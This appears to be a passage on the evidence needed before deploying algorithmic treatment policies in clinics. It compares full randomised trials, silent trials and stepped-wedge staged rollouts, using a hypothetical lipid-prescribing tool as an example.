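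Supporters of staged release can reply that a trial measuring complications may take two years to recruit patients and five to follow them, by which time the drugs and the software will have changed. No developer could repeat such a trial for every update. If a policy does lower complications by 2 percentage points, each year of delay for 100,000 patients means many avoidable heart attacks and kidney failures. Hospitals also often change prescribing guidelines and reminder systems without a trial.

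The argument from delay is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes the benefit that the trial is supposed to establish. If the policy raises the complication rate by 2 percentage points, using it for 100,000 patients causes 2,000 more complications. The point about updates is stronger. A reasonable rule would require a new trial when the maker adds a drug class or changes the reward, but accept retrospective tests and a silent trial when the maker only retrains the same design on newer records.

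In most cases, the evidence required should depend on how far the policy departs from usual care. Zhao similarly argues that more evidence should be required for actions that are more immediate and irreversible. A tool that only reorders drugs already recommended by guidelines could go into use after a silent trial and a period of close supervision. Duramax, which would start lipid drugs far more often than clinicians do, should have a randomised trial first, even though the drugs are familiar.

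Staged release can also be randomised. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, clinics start using the policy in random order, for example ten of 60 clinics every three months, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Every clinic eventually gets the policy, which makes the design easier to accept. The analysis has to allow for changes over time, because more clinics use the policy in later months. In this example, the last ten clinics would start 15 months after the first ten, which is long enough to compare HbA1c, hypoglycaemia and overrides but too short for most complications. To measure the effect on heart attacks, a health system would have to keep some clinics waiting for several years.
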